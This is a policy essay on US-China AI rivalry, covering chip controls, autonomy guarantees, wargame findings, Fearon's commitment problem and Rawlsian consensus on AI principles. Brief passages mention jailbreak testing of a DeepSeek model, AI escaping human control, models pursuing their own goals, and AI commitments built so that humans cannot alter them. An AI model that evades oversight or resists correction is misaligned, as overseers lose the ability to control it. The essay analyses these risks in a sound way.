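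The timing is also uncertain. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, whereas Anthropic's paper forecasts transformative AI by 2028. A slip of a year or so hardly refutes the forecast, but a longer contest gives China more time to build its own chip industry. It also requires more American administrations to keep the controls in place, and Washington has already loosened them more than once.

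Democracies' large advantage in computing power therefore looks fairly secure for the next year or two. It is much less certain that they can turn it into a lead in AI models that lasts long enough to matter for safety.

### Would democracies spend the lead on safety?

A lead gives developers only limited time for caution. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and chip controls set China back by another three months each year. Over two years, the Americans could delay their systems by a total of 14 months before China caught up. After that, they could delay by only three months a year without falling behind.

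Whether that is enough depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei believes an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. That is close to the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes to secure, but longer than the lead it could be sure of in May. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, far longer than any lead the US has over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would use the American lead only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and would then develop AI as slowly as possible without losing the race.

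If Lifland is right, a democratic lead cannot replace an agreement with China, however responsibly democracies use it.

Some evidence suggests that a developer in the lead will use its position carefully. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. With its help, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. The case is only mildly encouraging, however, because limiting a release for computer security is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than holding back its best model for a year.

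Anthropic also compares safety practices in the two countries. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This is good evidence that American developers took more care to prevent misuse. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, since a model can refuse to help criminals and still pursue goals of its own.

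Some of the strongest doubts come from inside the American companies. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who thinks Anthropic is trying its best, agreed that the danger was real and wrote that there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic had strong reasons to keep going, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

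A lead over China also does not protect Anthropic from competition with OpenAI. If American companies race one another, they can use up all the time the lead gives them without making anything safer. Amodei recognises this, so he wants companies in democracies to agree on limits and governments to help them overcome the legal obstacles. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and according to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay. A later White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. But evaluators can only report on how a company behaves. Someone still has to make it wait, and a government that thinks the leader wins everything has little reason to do so.

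### Would the leader's values stay good?

Amodei does not assume that democracies will stay free. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he warns that elected governments could use automated armies to entrench their power, and that AI could work out intimate details of every citizen's life from data the government can already buy. He proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, closing the loophole that lets agencies buy such data, and giving courts or a review panel a way to switch autonomous weapons off. He would also give anyone facing government action a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own.

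He is wary of companies as well as governments, and worries that neither can safely have full control of AI. Anthropic's answer is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

These safeguards may come too late, because a democracy could gain a decisive lead before it has laws to stop its own leaders from abusing it. The US already restricts chip exports, but Amodei's protections for civil liberties were still proposals in June 2026. He complains in the same essay that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. Everyone in the coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression, but the other members might struggle to enforce that rule against the US because they would depend on it for chips and defence.

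Defenders can answer that the US only has to be easier to correct than China, not virtuous. American voters can remove a president, judges can block an order and reporters can expose a secret programme. This is probably the best argument for preferring a democratic lead, and it holds even for people who dislike much of what the American government does. Shultz, for example, objects that the US is the one country now relying on AI for military dominance, with Anthropic's support. But the argument depends on elections, courts and a free press keeping their power, and Amodei fears AI could weaken them. Rendall and colleagues raised the same worry about an American monopoly.

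Bauschard sees a deeper problem in Amodei's argument. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he writes about China he assumes that it will obey whichever government owns it. If AI is powerful enough to overturn the balance between states, the winner might not still be in charge. The leader's values would matter only if the leader had solved alignment, so the case for a democratic lead depends on democracies using that lead to work on safety.

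### Beijing's reply and the security dilemma

China's government rejected Amodei's September essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. He called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said it was full of measures to contain China.

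Beijing did not reject cooperation on safety, but the terms were in dispute. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on setting up a system to manage AI security risks. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the US wanted China's help with safety while restricting its access to the most advanced computing power.

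Amodei's language may also make agreement harder. A letter to the editor in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argues that China can hardly be expected to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". The writer cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but admits that the study did not examine political leaders.

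Other critics say that the strategy feeds the security dilemma. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Amodei for never mentioning the dilemma and for making a spiral of hostility more likely. Bauschard warns that a large American lead could convince China that it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which suggested that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the companies' work before their advantage became permanent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also links winner-takes-all thinking to a greater risk of war over Taiwan.

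Supporters of a democratic lead answer that China is already competing. Anthropic notes that Chinese military strategists hope AI will help them catch up with American forces and then surpass them, so American restraint alone would not end the rivalry. Bauschard agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues. Supporters also argue that strength makes agreement easier. Anthropic thinks talks with China on safety have the best prospects when the US has a large lead, because the US can then offer or withhold more.

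Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued almost the opposite in Lawfare in March 2025. They think a truce makes more sense the closer two powers are in AI development, because both would then get transformative AI at about the same time and neither would have to fear that the other would suddenly dominate. Both views have some merit, since a state that is far behind may be readier to accept limits but also has more reason to fear that the leader will ignore them later.

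Amodei's third answer is that the coalition would be open to others, ideally the whole world, and that every member would keep full authority over its own affairs. But members would have to give up AI-powered repression, so China's leaders could join only by changing how they rule. They may see that condition as little different from a demand for a new political system. They would have to change less under Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference, but they would have to trust a rival that had already won.

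*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the US should threaten to throttle China's progress in order to win limits that bind both countries. The threat helps the US bargain only if Washington is willing to ease the pressure once China agrees. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep the chip controls while the two governments coordinate, which would leave China in second place and give it less reason to sign.

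## The view that rival systems must first guarantee each other's survival

A government might accept second place in AI if it were sure it would survive. Supporters of an autonomy guarantee think states with opposed political systems need this assurance before they will restrain themselves. Each state would promise not to use AI to overthrow or absorb the other, whoever gets ahead. Without that promise, slowing down is too risky for either side, because the one that does may end up under the other's rule.

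Solving alignment would not remove this fear, because the United States and China would each still have to worry about a superintelligence that obeyed the other. A government can therefore want its rival's AI project to be careful and still fear that the project will succeed.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define "trampling" as a state using a decisive AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. They think such an advantage may never be technically possible. But a state that believed a rival could gain one might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. They therefore ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not trample them even if it could.

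### How the Intelligence Rising games work

Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to favour an autonomy guarantee by watching people play Intelligence Rising, a game in which two teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two represent technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. They ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Most games had 8 to 12 players.

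Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides how to use its research capacity. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have chosen, and they can keep moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens based on each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic strength, sometimes rolling dice. As AI advances, it causes new problems that lower a global stability score if nobody deals with them. The score starts at 7 out of 10 and can drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

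The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Often several teams reach this point on the final turn. Each rolls separately, and one unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone.

### When the losing side attacks

By the later turns the companies had usually sided with their own governments, and in quite a few games the trailing bloc attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI, even when the leader had done its safety work well. The players expected a Chinese system to spread Chinese values and an American one to spread Western values, and the losing side fought to prevent its rival's values from becoming permanent. War never improved the outcome of a game, and it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave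 everyone a reason to rush. In a few games the players used nuclear weapons.

The facilitators concluded that the best outcomes often require an agreement that protects the autonomy and values of states with opposed ideologies. They consider such an agreement critical if a single AI system comes to dominate the world. They live in Britain and the US and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, yet over the years they became more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected Western states. Losing the race but keeping their way of life seemed to them far better than a global catastrophe.

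The games gave less reason to expect states to keep such promises. Governments that left negotiations until the end usually failed to find terms that both sides could accept. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research resources chose to cheat. No team delayed its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on rigorous checks.

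### What the games can and cannot show

These lessons are the recollections of three people, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox, who helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the study. They were meant to fill in a form after each game, but did so for only 17 of the 43. Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who had run none of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each then separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers should know, which storylines kept recurring and how the facilitators' views had changed. Saeri then led a session in which they sorted the answers into groups on virtual sticky notes and discussed them.

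The conclusion about autonomy came from the third question, so it reflects how three people changed their minds. The study does not count the games that included an autonomy agreement or compare how games ended with and without one. The attacks are somewhat better documented, as a recurring pattern of play, but the facilitators give no figure more precise than "quite a few".

The players were not typical of the people who would make these decisions. They tended to be young, educated, affluent and from Europe or North America. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, which probably made the play better informed. But five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI. None took place in China, although eight were online. The way players portrayed China therefore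 mostly reflected Western ideas of it, and many were visibly less comfortable in Chinese roles. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one.

The rules may also have encouraged attacks, since players who start a war on the last turn don't have to face its consequences. But a state that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage might also think it had only one last chance to act.

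The games show that people who know a good deal about AI can end up starting a war over a system that works safely. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously and to look for agreements that would prevent such a war. But the games provide very little evidence about how likely real governments are to do the same.

### China's principle of sovereignty

China's government already asks for something close to an autonomy guarantee. Non-interference has been an official principle of Chinese foreign policy since the 1950s. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China agreed that countries should respect one another's sovereignty whatever their social systems. Patell and Guest count both the communiqué and the UN Charter among America's public pledges to respect sovereignty.

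The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023, applies the principle to AI. It calls on countries to respect other countries' sovereignty when supplying them with AI products, and it opposes using AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social system. It also states that all countries, whatever their political systems, have an equal right to develop and use AI.

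China has therefore endorsed much of what a guarantee would contain, but the two governments would interpret it differently. China considers Taiwan part of its territory, so it could sign the guarantee and still claim a right to take the island by force. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Taiwan, the two Koreas and Russia's attempts to annex its neighbours' land as conflicts that might make such agreements impossible.

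Speech would be another difficulty. If an American chatbot told Chinese users about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, its makers would say it was answering a question, while a Chinese official could call it interference in China's social order. The US could promise not to conquer China or bring down its government without giving up any value most Americans hold, but it could not so easily promise to stop American companies from telling Chinese people about their own history.

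### Whether abundance makes sharing easier

The engineer Eric Drexler offers a reason to think that rivals could accept each other's success. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he argued that AI could increase the world's resources so much that fighting over them would no longer make sense. He assumed that people value wealth roughly by its logarithm, so that each tenfold increase adds the same benefit.

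Suppose two states each hold half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one state takes 90 per cent of it, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, a state left with only a tenth of it is still 200 times richer than before. The other state also gains little from being greedy. An equal split would make each state 1,000 times richer, which is three tenfold steps, and taking 90 per cent would add only about a quarter of a step. If each step is worth the same to the greedy state, and failure would leave it no richer than it is today, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is better than 92 per cent. A failed attempt at world domination would probably leave it much worse off than it is today.

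Drexler wanted researchers to work out policies that could satisfy both the US military and the Chinese Communist Party, so that governments would have them ready when AI visibly began to transform the economy. He also hoped for weapons that could only be used for defense, which would let rivals protect themselves without alarming each other.

The argument works best for things that growth can multiply, such as energy. Growth cannot multiply a disputed territory such as Taiwan, and a government that considers its rival's system illegitimate will not necessarily accept it because both countries are rich. Jens Jørund Tyssedal, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts the abundance itself, calling it a mirage and arguing that AI cannot end scarcity. Drexler's assumption of a logarithmic scale creates another problem, because it makes ending up with nothing infinitely bad. A state that feared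 losing everything would therefore take almost any risk to prevent it. States would still need a guarantee of survival, although abundance would make one easier to offer.

### Managing disagreement instead of ending it

An autonomy guarantee also assumes that rivals can cooperate without agreeing on what is right. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) defend that assumption in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing … quilt*. They argue that many disagreements persist however much people learn or talk, and they object to the idea, common among AI safety researchers, that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. Instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they would ask an older question, "How can we live together?"

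Leibo and colleagues compare society to a quilt of very different patches, an image they borrow from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise hold society together. People can obey a rule they think is wrong because they accept the procedure behind it, somebody forces them to, it serves their interests or they are used to it. Leibo and colleagues want AI to fit into this arrangement. Communities could adapt systems to their own norms, and many centres of authority, rather than one, would govern those systems.

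They are writing about communities, though, and most of their examples come from within societies that have a government. When the US Supreme Court ordered schools to desegregate, the federal government enforced the ruling on people who hated it. Nobody can enforce an agreement on the United States or China that way, so one between them would have to rest on interest, habit and respect for procedure, and habits have had little time to form on AI. Still, the two countries already trade, fly in each other's airspace and send each other mail under common rules, even though they still disagree about liberty.

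### Would a guarantee protect oppression?

A promise not to overthrow a government protects it from outsiders but does nothing for the people living under that government. If Beijing used AI to tighten its hold on Xinjiang, an American government that had signed such a guarantee would have given up one possible means of stopping it. The promise is more troubling than Cold War coexistence was, because AI could keep a regime in power permanently and lock in its values. The facilitators admit that their agreement would let opposed forms of government "persist indefinitely".

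Patell and Guest answer the related complaint that reassuring adversaries is an undeserved concession. They argue that the US would do it for its own benefit, because a war with another great power would do the US enormous harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the US sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than trying to make them better at winning a war. This is a good answer to an American who asks what the country would get in return, but a prisoner in Xinjiang could reasonably object to the concession for reasons unrelated to American security.

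A better reply is that the alternatives might not free anyone. A war over AI could kill many of the people it was meant to free, and a race could end with an AI that nobody controlled. A narrow guarantee would also leave governments free to criticise each other, accept refugees and refuse to sell surveillance technology. Leibo and colleagues deny that living with disagreement means "anything goes", and note that such arrangements often depend on widespread condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. Drexler thought that people could reduce oppression in a stable way without changing anyone's relative status, but did not explain how.

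The strength of the objection depends largely on how long the guarantee would last and what it would cover. A promise that both sides had to renew every ten years would entrench oppression less than a permanent one, but would also reassure them less.

### Could a state with superintelligence break its promise?

The other objection is that a guarantee fails when a state needs it. Both sides have reasons to promise restraint before either has superintelligence, but the side that gets it first may then have no reason to keep its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and the standard account is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

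War is costly, so there should always be some peaceful deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One answer is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep it. He compared them to two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Knowing they will meet again does not help, because trusting the wrong person once can get a man killed.

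The same problem arises when one state is growing stronger. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 unit a year. Both value each year's benefits at 90 per cent of the previous year's, so holding it for ever is worth 10 units. Each side would lose 1 unit by fighting a war, and the winner would keep the prize. This year the declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Next year its rival's AI will mature, and that chance will fall to 20 per cent and stay there.

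If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70 per cent of 10 units, minus the cost of war, which is 6 units.

If the declining state waits, it will be much weaker. From next year, fighting would bring it only 1 unit (20 per cent of 10, minus 1), so its rival need not offer more than that. Even if the rival gave up the entire prize this year, the declining state would get 1 unit now and 1 unit next year, which is worth 0.9 today. The total of 1.9 is less than it would get by attacking now.

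Yet both states would prefer a lasting compromise to war. If the declining state received 65 per cent of the prize every year, it would get 6.5 units and its rival 3.5, while war now would give the rival only 2. But next year the rival could demand 90 per cent, and nobody could stop it. The declining state knows this, so it does not believe the rival's promise to keep to the compromise.

In general, if the rising state's chance of victory is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later, *δ* is the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's, and *c* is what war costs the declining state, then the declining state attacks when

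*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

A large enough jump in one state's power leads to war unless war would be very destructive. The declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. Fearon thought this was partly why Germany risked war in 1914. Russia was growing stronger, and it could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it had the power to do as it liked.

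The two states in this model understand each other, and neither wants war for its own sake. Their distrust comes from their situation, so more dialogue would not help. But conflicting values, which the models of AI races represent as enmity, would give the declining state more to fight for.

Superintelligence could be an extreme case, shifting power suddenly and leaving the loser almost no chance. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states would do better to cooperate than to race, but also that no realistic commitment could change their incentives when survival is at stake.

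Patell and Guest take the problem seriously and add that even a sincere government may be replaced at the next election, or change its mind once it has overwhelming power. They go through the usual ways states make promises believable, most of which work badly here. Breaking a public pledge might do a president little political harm, because American voters may not mind if a broken promise to an adversary benefits them. Spending money doesn't prove good intentions either, since a state that planned to trample its rivals would also spend it to avoid an attack in the meantime.

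Offering AI chips as a hostage might work better. The US could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the US attacked an adversary, the host country could seize or destroy them. But the US might capture the chips in the same operation, or be so powerful by then that it could do without them.

The most ambitious idea is to build the promise into the AI, so that American systems would refuse to help destroy another state. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and adversaries would need verification methods good enough to rule out secret systems. The system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same restriction. Such a guarantee could be dangerous, because it would be most believable if nobody could change the AI's goals, and people stay in control of AI partly by being able to change them. *Multi-Agent Risks from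 Advanced AI* (2025) similarly notes that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives states a reason to hand more decisions to machines.

But the case for a guarantee does not depend on complete trust. Patell and Guest point out that a real adversary would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the US was about to get one, and whether the US would use it to override others' interests. The adversary might also expect to catch up later. Several imperfect assurances together might then make waiting look better than nuclear war.

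Guarantees of survival would have to come early. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that some solutions are available only while nobody knows who will gain power. A state that might lose has good reason to support protection for losers. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the US would wait until it was clearly winning to promise not to interfere, and by then it would no longer have that reason.

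As a different remedy, Fearon suggests that the rising state give away some of the sources of its strength. European powers once did something similar when they let rivals gain territory to match their own conquests. With AI, the leader could help the other side build a comparable system, or at least agree not to stop it from doing so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagine China promising that Western states could still develop their own transformative AI after China did. The guarantee would then be a modus vivendi, which depends less on the leader's good faith than on the balance of power. But the world would have to survive two such systems instead of one, and either could escape control.

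## The view that agreements last only on common values

A modus vivendi of this kind may be the most that the United States and China can manage at first. People who hold the fourth view expect it to fail. They think a rule on AI will last only if each side supports it for reasons drawn from its own values, because only then would a side keep the rule after becoming strong enough to break it.

The argument comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who was mainly concerned with citizens who have to share a country. Few writers on AI claim that no treaty can survive without common values, but some use his reasoning when they call for global principles.

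### Rawls on truces and consensus

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), Rawls used a treaty between two rival states as his typical case of a modus vivendi. Prudent negotiators draft the terms so everyone can see that neither state would gain by breaking them. Each state then keeps the treaty out of national interest, including its interest in a reputation for keeping its word. But both remain ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

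In an overlapping consensus, people who disagree about the meaning and purpose of life accept the same political principles, each for moral reasons. Rawls imagined three groups that support basic liberties. Religious believers support them because their faith teaches toleration, and followers of Kant or Mill because they value autonomy or individuality. The third group has no wider philosophy behind its support, but thinks these political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

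Rawls distinguished a consensus from a truce by asking whether each group would still support the rule if that group became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test. Both believed a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either would have ended toleration once it was strong enough.

French history fits his argument well. The Edict of Nantes of 1598 gave Protestants the right to worship in many places and let them keep fortified towns. The crown broke their military power in the 1620s, and in 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict.

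### What a sudden lead does to a truce

In France the balance shifted over decades. With AI it might shift in months, if Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead in superintelligence could be decisive. Rawls did not put his argument in numbers, but a simple example shows why this matters. Suppose a state would gain *g* by breaking a rule and lose *c* through its rival's response, and that it values the rule itself at *v*. It keeps the rule as long as

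*c* + *v* > *g*.

In a pure modus vivendi, neither state values the rule for its own sake. While the two states are equally powerful, breaking the rule might bring a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, so both keep it. If one state then pulls ahead, it could gain 9 by breaking the rule, and its weakened rival could impose a loss of only 2. The stronger state will then break the rule unless it values the rule itself at more than 7.

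A government that approved of the rule only mildly, valuing it at 3, would therefore break it despite sincerely endorsing it. The larger the prize for breaking the rule, the more firmly a state has to believe in it to comply, and superintelligence could be the largest prize any state has ever competed for.

Some political scientists think that self-interest can sustain agreements better than Rawls allowed. Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that parties which lose an election accept the result because they expect a chance to win later, and because they would lose a lot by revolting. Power can then change hands many times under rules that nobody particularly likes. But this depends on the losers expecting another chance. If one state's lead in AI could become permanent, its rival would not expect one, and Rawls's worry would apply again.

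His argument is also much stronger against some rules than others. Even a government with a huge lead has a selfish reason to keep its own AI under control, but it has much less reason to keep a promise to develop AI slowly or to leave its rival alone. Common values matter most for rules that protect the weaker side from the stronger one.

### Societies that are not liberal

The three groups in Rawls's example live in a constitutional democracy, and he thought they could draw on three centuries of democratic thought and practice. The United States and China share no such tradition. Rawls left relations between states for later work and discussed them most fully in *The Law of Peoples* (1999).

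In *The Law of Peoples*, John Rawls asked which rules liberal societies could share with societies that are not liberal. He thought liberal peoples should accept what he called "decent" peoples as equals. A decent people does not pursue its aims through aggression. It respects basic human rights and has some way of consulting the groups within it, even if its citizens do not vote as equals. Rawls's example was Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country where only Muslims can hold high office but people of other religions can practise freely and have a voice.

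Rawls argues that liberal and decent peoples would agree to respect one another's independence, keep treaties, fight only in self-defence and help societies too poor or disorganised to govern themselves well. His short list of human rights includes life, personal property, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience, but not the right to vote or the full freedom of speech that Americans enjoy. He also holds that liberal peoples should not press decent ones to become liberal.

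The view therefore does not require China to become a democracy, but China would have to meet Rawls's conditions, and many people would point to Xinjiang as proof that it does not. Rawls called states that refuse to follow the common rules "outlaw states". He held that liberal peoples do not have to tolerate them and may intervene in grave cases. If China is an outlaw state, his theory gives little reason to hope for more than a truce with one of the two countries that matter most for AI.

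Critics attacked the book from opposite directions. Some liberals thought that Rawls conceded too much to undemocratic governments. Others pointed out that in his theory liberal peoples first agree on the principles among themselves, and decent peoples then accept them.

### Gabriel's search for principles for AI

Treaties regulate what governments and companies do, but somebody also has to decide what AI systems should value. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applied Rawls's ideas to that problem. He argued that engineers should not try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if they found it, they could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, and a powerful technology built on one moral doctrine would impose that doctrine on people who reject it.

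One alternative is for each society to align AI with its own principles of justice. Gabriel thought this could work only up to a point. Some societies support oppressive practices, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to use AI however they like. Even decent moral systems can conflict. Advanced AI may also be hard to divide into national versions, as the internet was, because its basic design has effects everywhere.

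Gabriel therefore looked for principles that could gain a global overlapping consensus, and considered human rights the most promising candidate. People have defended human rights from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian starting points. But rights against being harmed, which have wide support, give an AI system little guidance about what to do, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a machine.

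Another of Rawls's methods is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thought they would probably want AI to be safe from accident and misuse. More tentatively, he thought they would want opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A vote or public deliberation could also give principles legitimacy that a philosopher's argument cannot.

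If both countries' AI systems followed principles that both countries could endorse, each would have less to fear from the other's AI when it worked as intended. But each would still need proof that the other had built those principles in.

In 2020 Gabriel thought it might be premature to talk of an overlapping consensus. The principles in such a consensus would have to be intercultural, specific enough to guide action, and stable enough that people would still support them after seeing them in practice.

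### Two attempts to write common principles down

The broadest attempt came in November 2021, when all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. They included China and the UK (Computer Weekly, *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*, 2021). The United States was not a member at the time and had only observed the drafting. It rejoined in 2023, but announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

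Parts of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) resemble what Rawls described. UNESCO's member states let individuals and groups define a good quality of life, as long as they respect human rights. The states agreed that people may hand over control to AI in limited contexts but must make that decision themselves, and that as a rule AI should not make life-and-death decisions. They also agreed that nobody should use AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes".

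China's support for that last clause is striking, given how its security agencies use AI in Xinjiang. Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that the members included countries known to use AI for such surveillance. Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's lead spokeswoman for the text, called these technologies invasive but did not single out any country, according to South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. A government that watches millions of people can always say it is fighting crime, not conducting "mass surveillance". It also risks little by signing, because the Recommendation is voluntary.

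The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, chose a binding treaty. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it had 21 signatories by October 2026. They were the EU, 15 states in Europe and the Caucasus, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China, India, Russia and every African country had not signed.

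Only the EU has ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it did in May 2026. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, and at least three of them must be Council of Europe member states, which the EU is not. The United States signed the convention the day it opened for signature, under President Biden, but has not ratified it.

The signatories also kept a good deal of freedom. The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. They can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures".

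UNESCO won almost every country's support for its recommendation on AI ethics by making it non-binding, while the Council of Europe's binding AI convention attracted far fewer countries. People who think agreements last only on common values would expect this, but larger groups often settle for weaker terms even when their members have similar values. The convention's slow ratification is harder to reconcile with this view. Most of the signatories are democracies that profess the same principles, yet two years later hardly any had ratified it. Common values may help an agreement last, but they do not ensure that governments ratify it quickly.

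### The same words with different meanings

UNESCO and the Council of Europe were working in a field where companies, governments and professional bodies had already produced scores of ethical codes for AI. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 of them in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019). They found that the codes converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Transparency appeared in 73 documents and privacy in 47, but no principle appeared in all 84.

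Later researchers found more overlap. Jessica Fjeld, Nele Achten and colleagues examined 36 prominent documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and sorted their contents into eight themes. Fairness appeared in every document, safety and security in 81 per cent and human control in 69 per cent. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues looked at 200 documents in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023) and identified 17 recurring principles. Transparency was again the most common, followed by a group that included reliability and safety.

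These comparisons are a poor guide to what people around the world believe. Jobin and colleagues included only documents in English, French, German, Greek or Italian, so they could have missed untranslated Chinese codes. Gabriel notes that companies produced the largest share of the documents, and that Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Corrêa and colleagues also found few documents from Africa or South America.

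The bigger problem is that people can mean different things by the same words. Jobin and her co-authors found substantial disagreement about how to interpret the principles, why they matter, whom they bind and how to carry them out. Rawls's overlapping consensus allows people to have different reasons for accepting a rule, but it has to be the same rule. One person who calls for fairness may want an AI system to judge applicants without bias, while another wants the benefits of AI to reach the poor. Two governments can both endorse privacy when one means protection from advertisers and the other means protection from the police.

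The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, whom Gabriel quotes, warned against celebrating principles that "hide deep political and normative disagreement". Vague wording may still help start a conversation, but it is dangerous if governments mistake it for agreement and discover in a crisis that they had promised different things.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

If states struggle to agree on common principles, they might do better to cooperate without them. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) argued that cooperation does not require agreement on principles for every area of AI. People can also agree on a practical question while disagreeing about the values behind it. The paper was written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues, a group that included researchers in Britain and China. They thought misunderstanding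 between cultures was a larger obstacle than fundamental disagreement, and recommended translating more documents and bringing researchers from different regions together more often.

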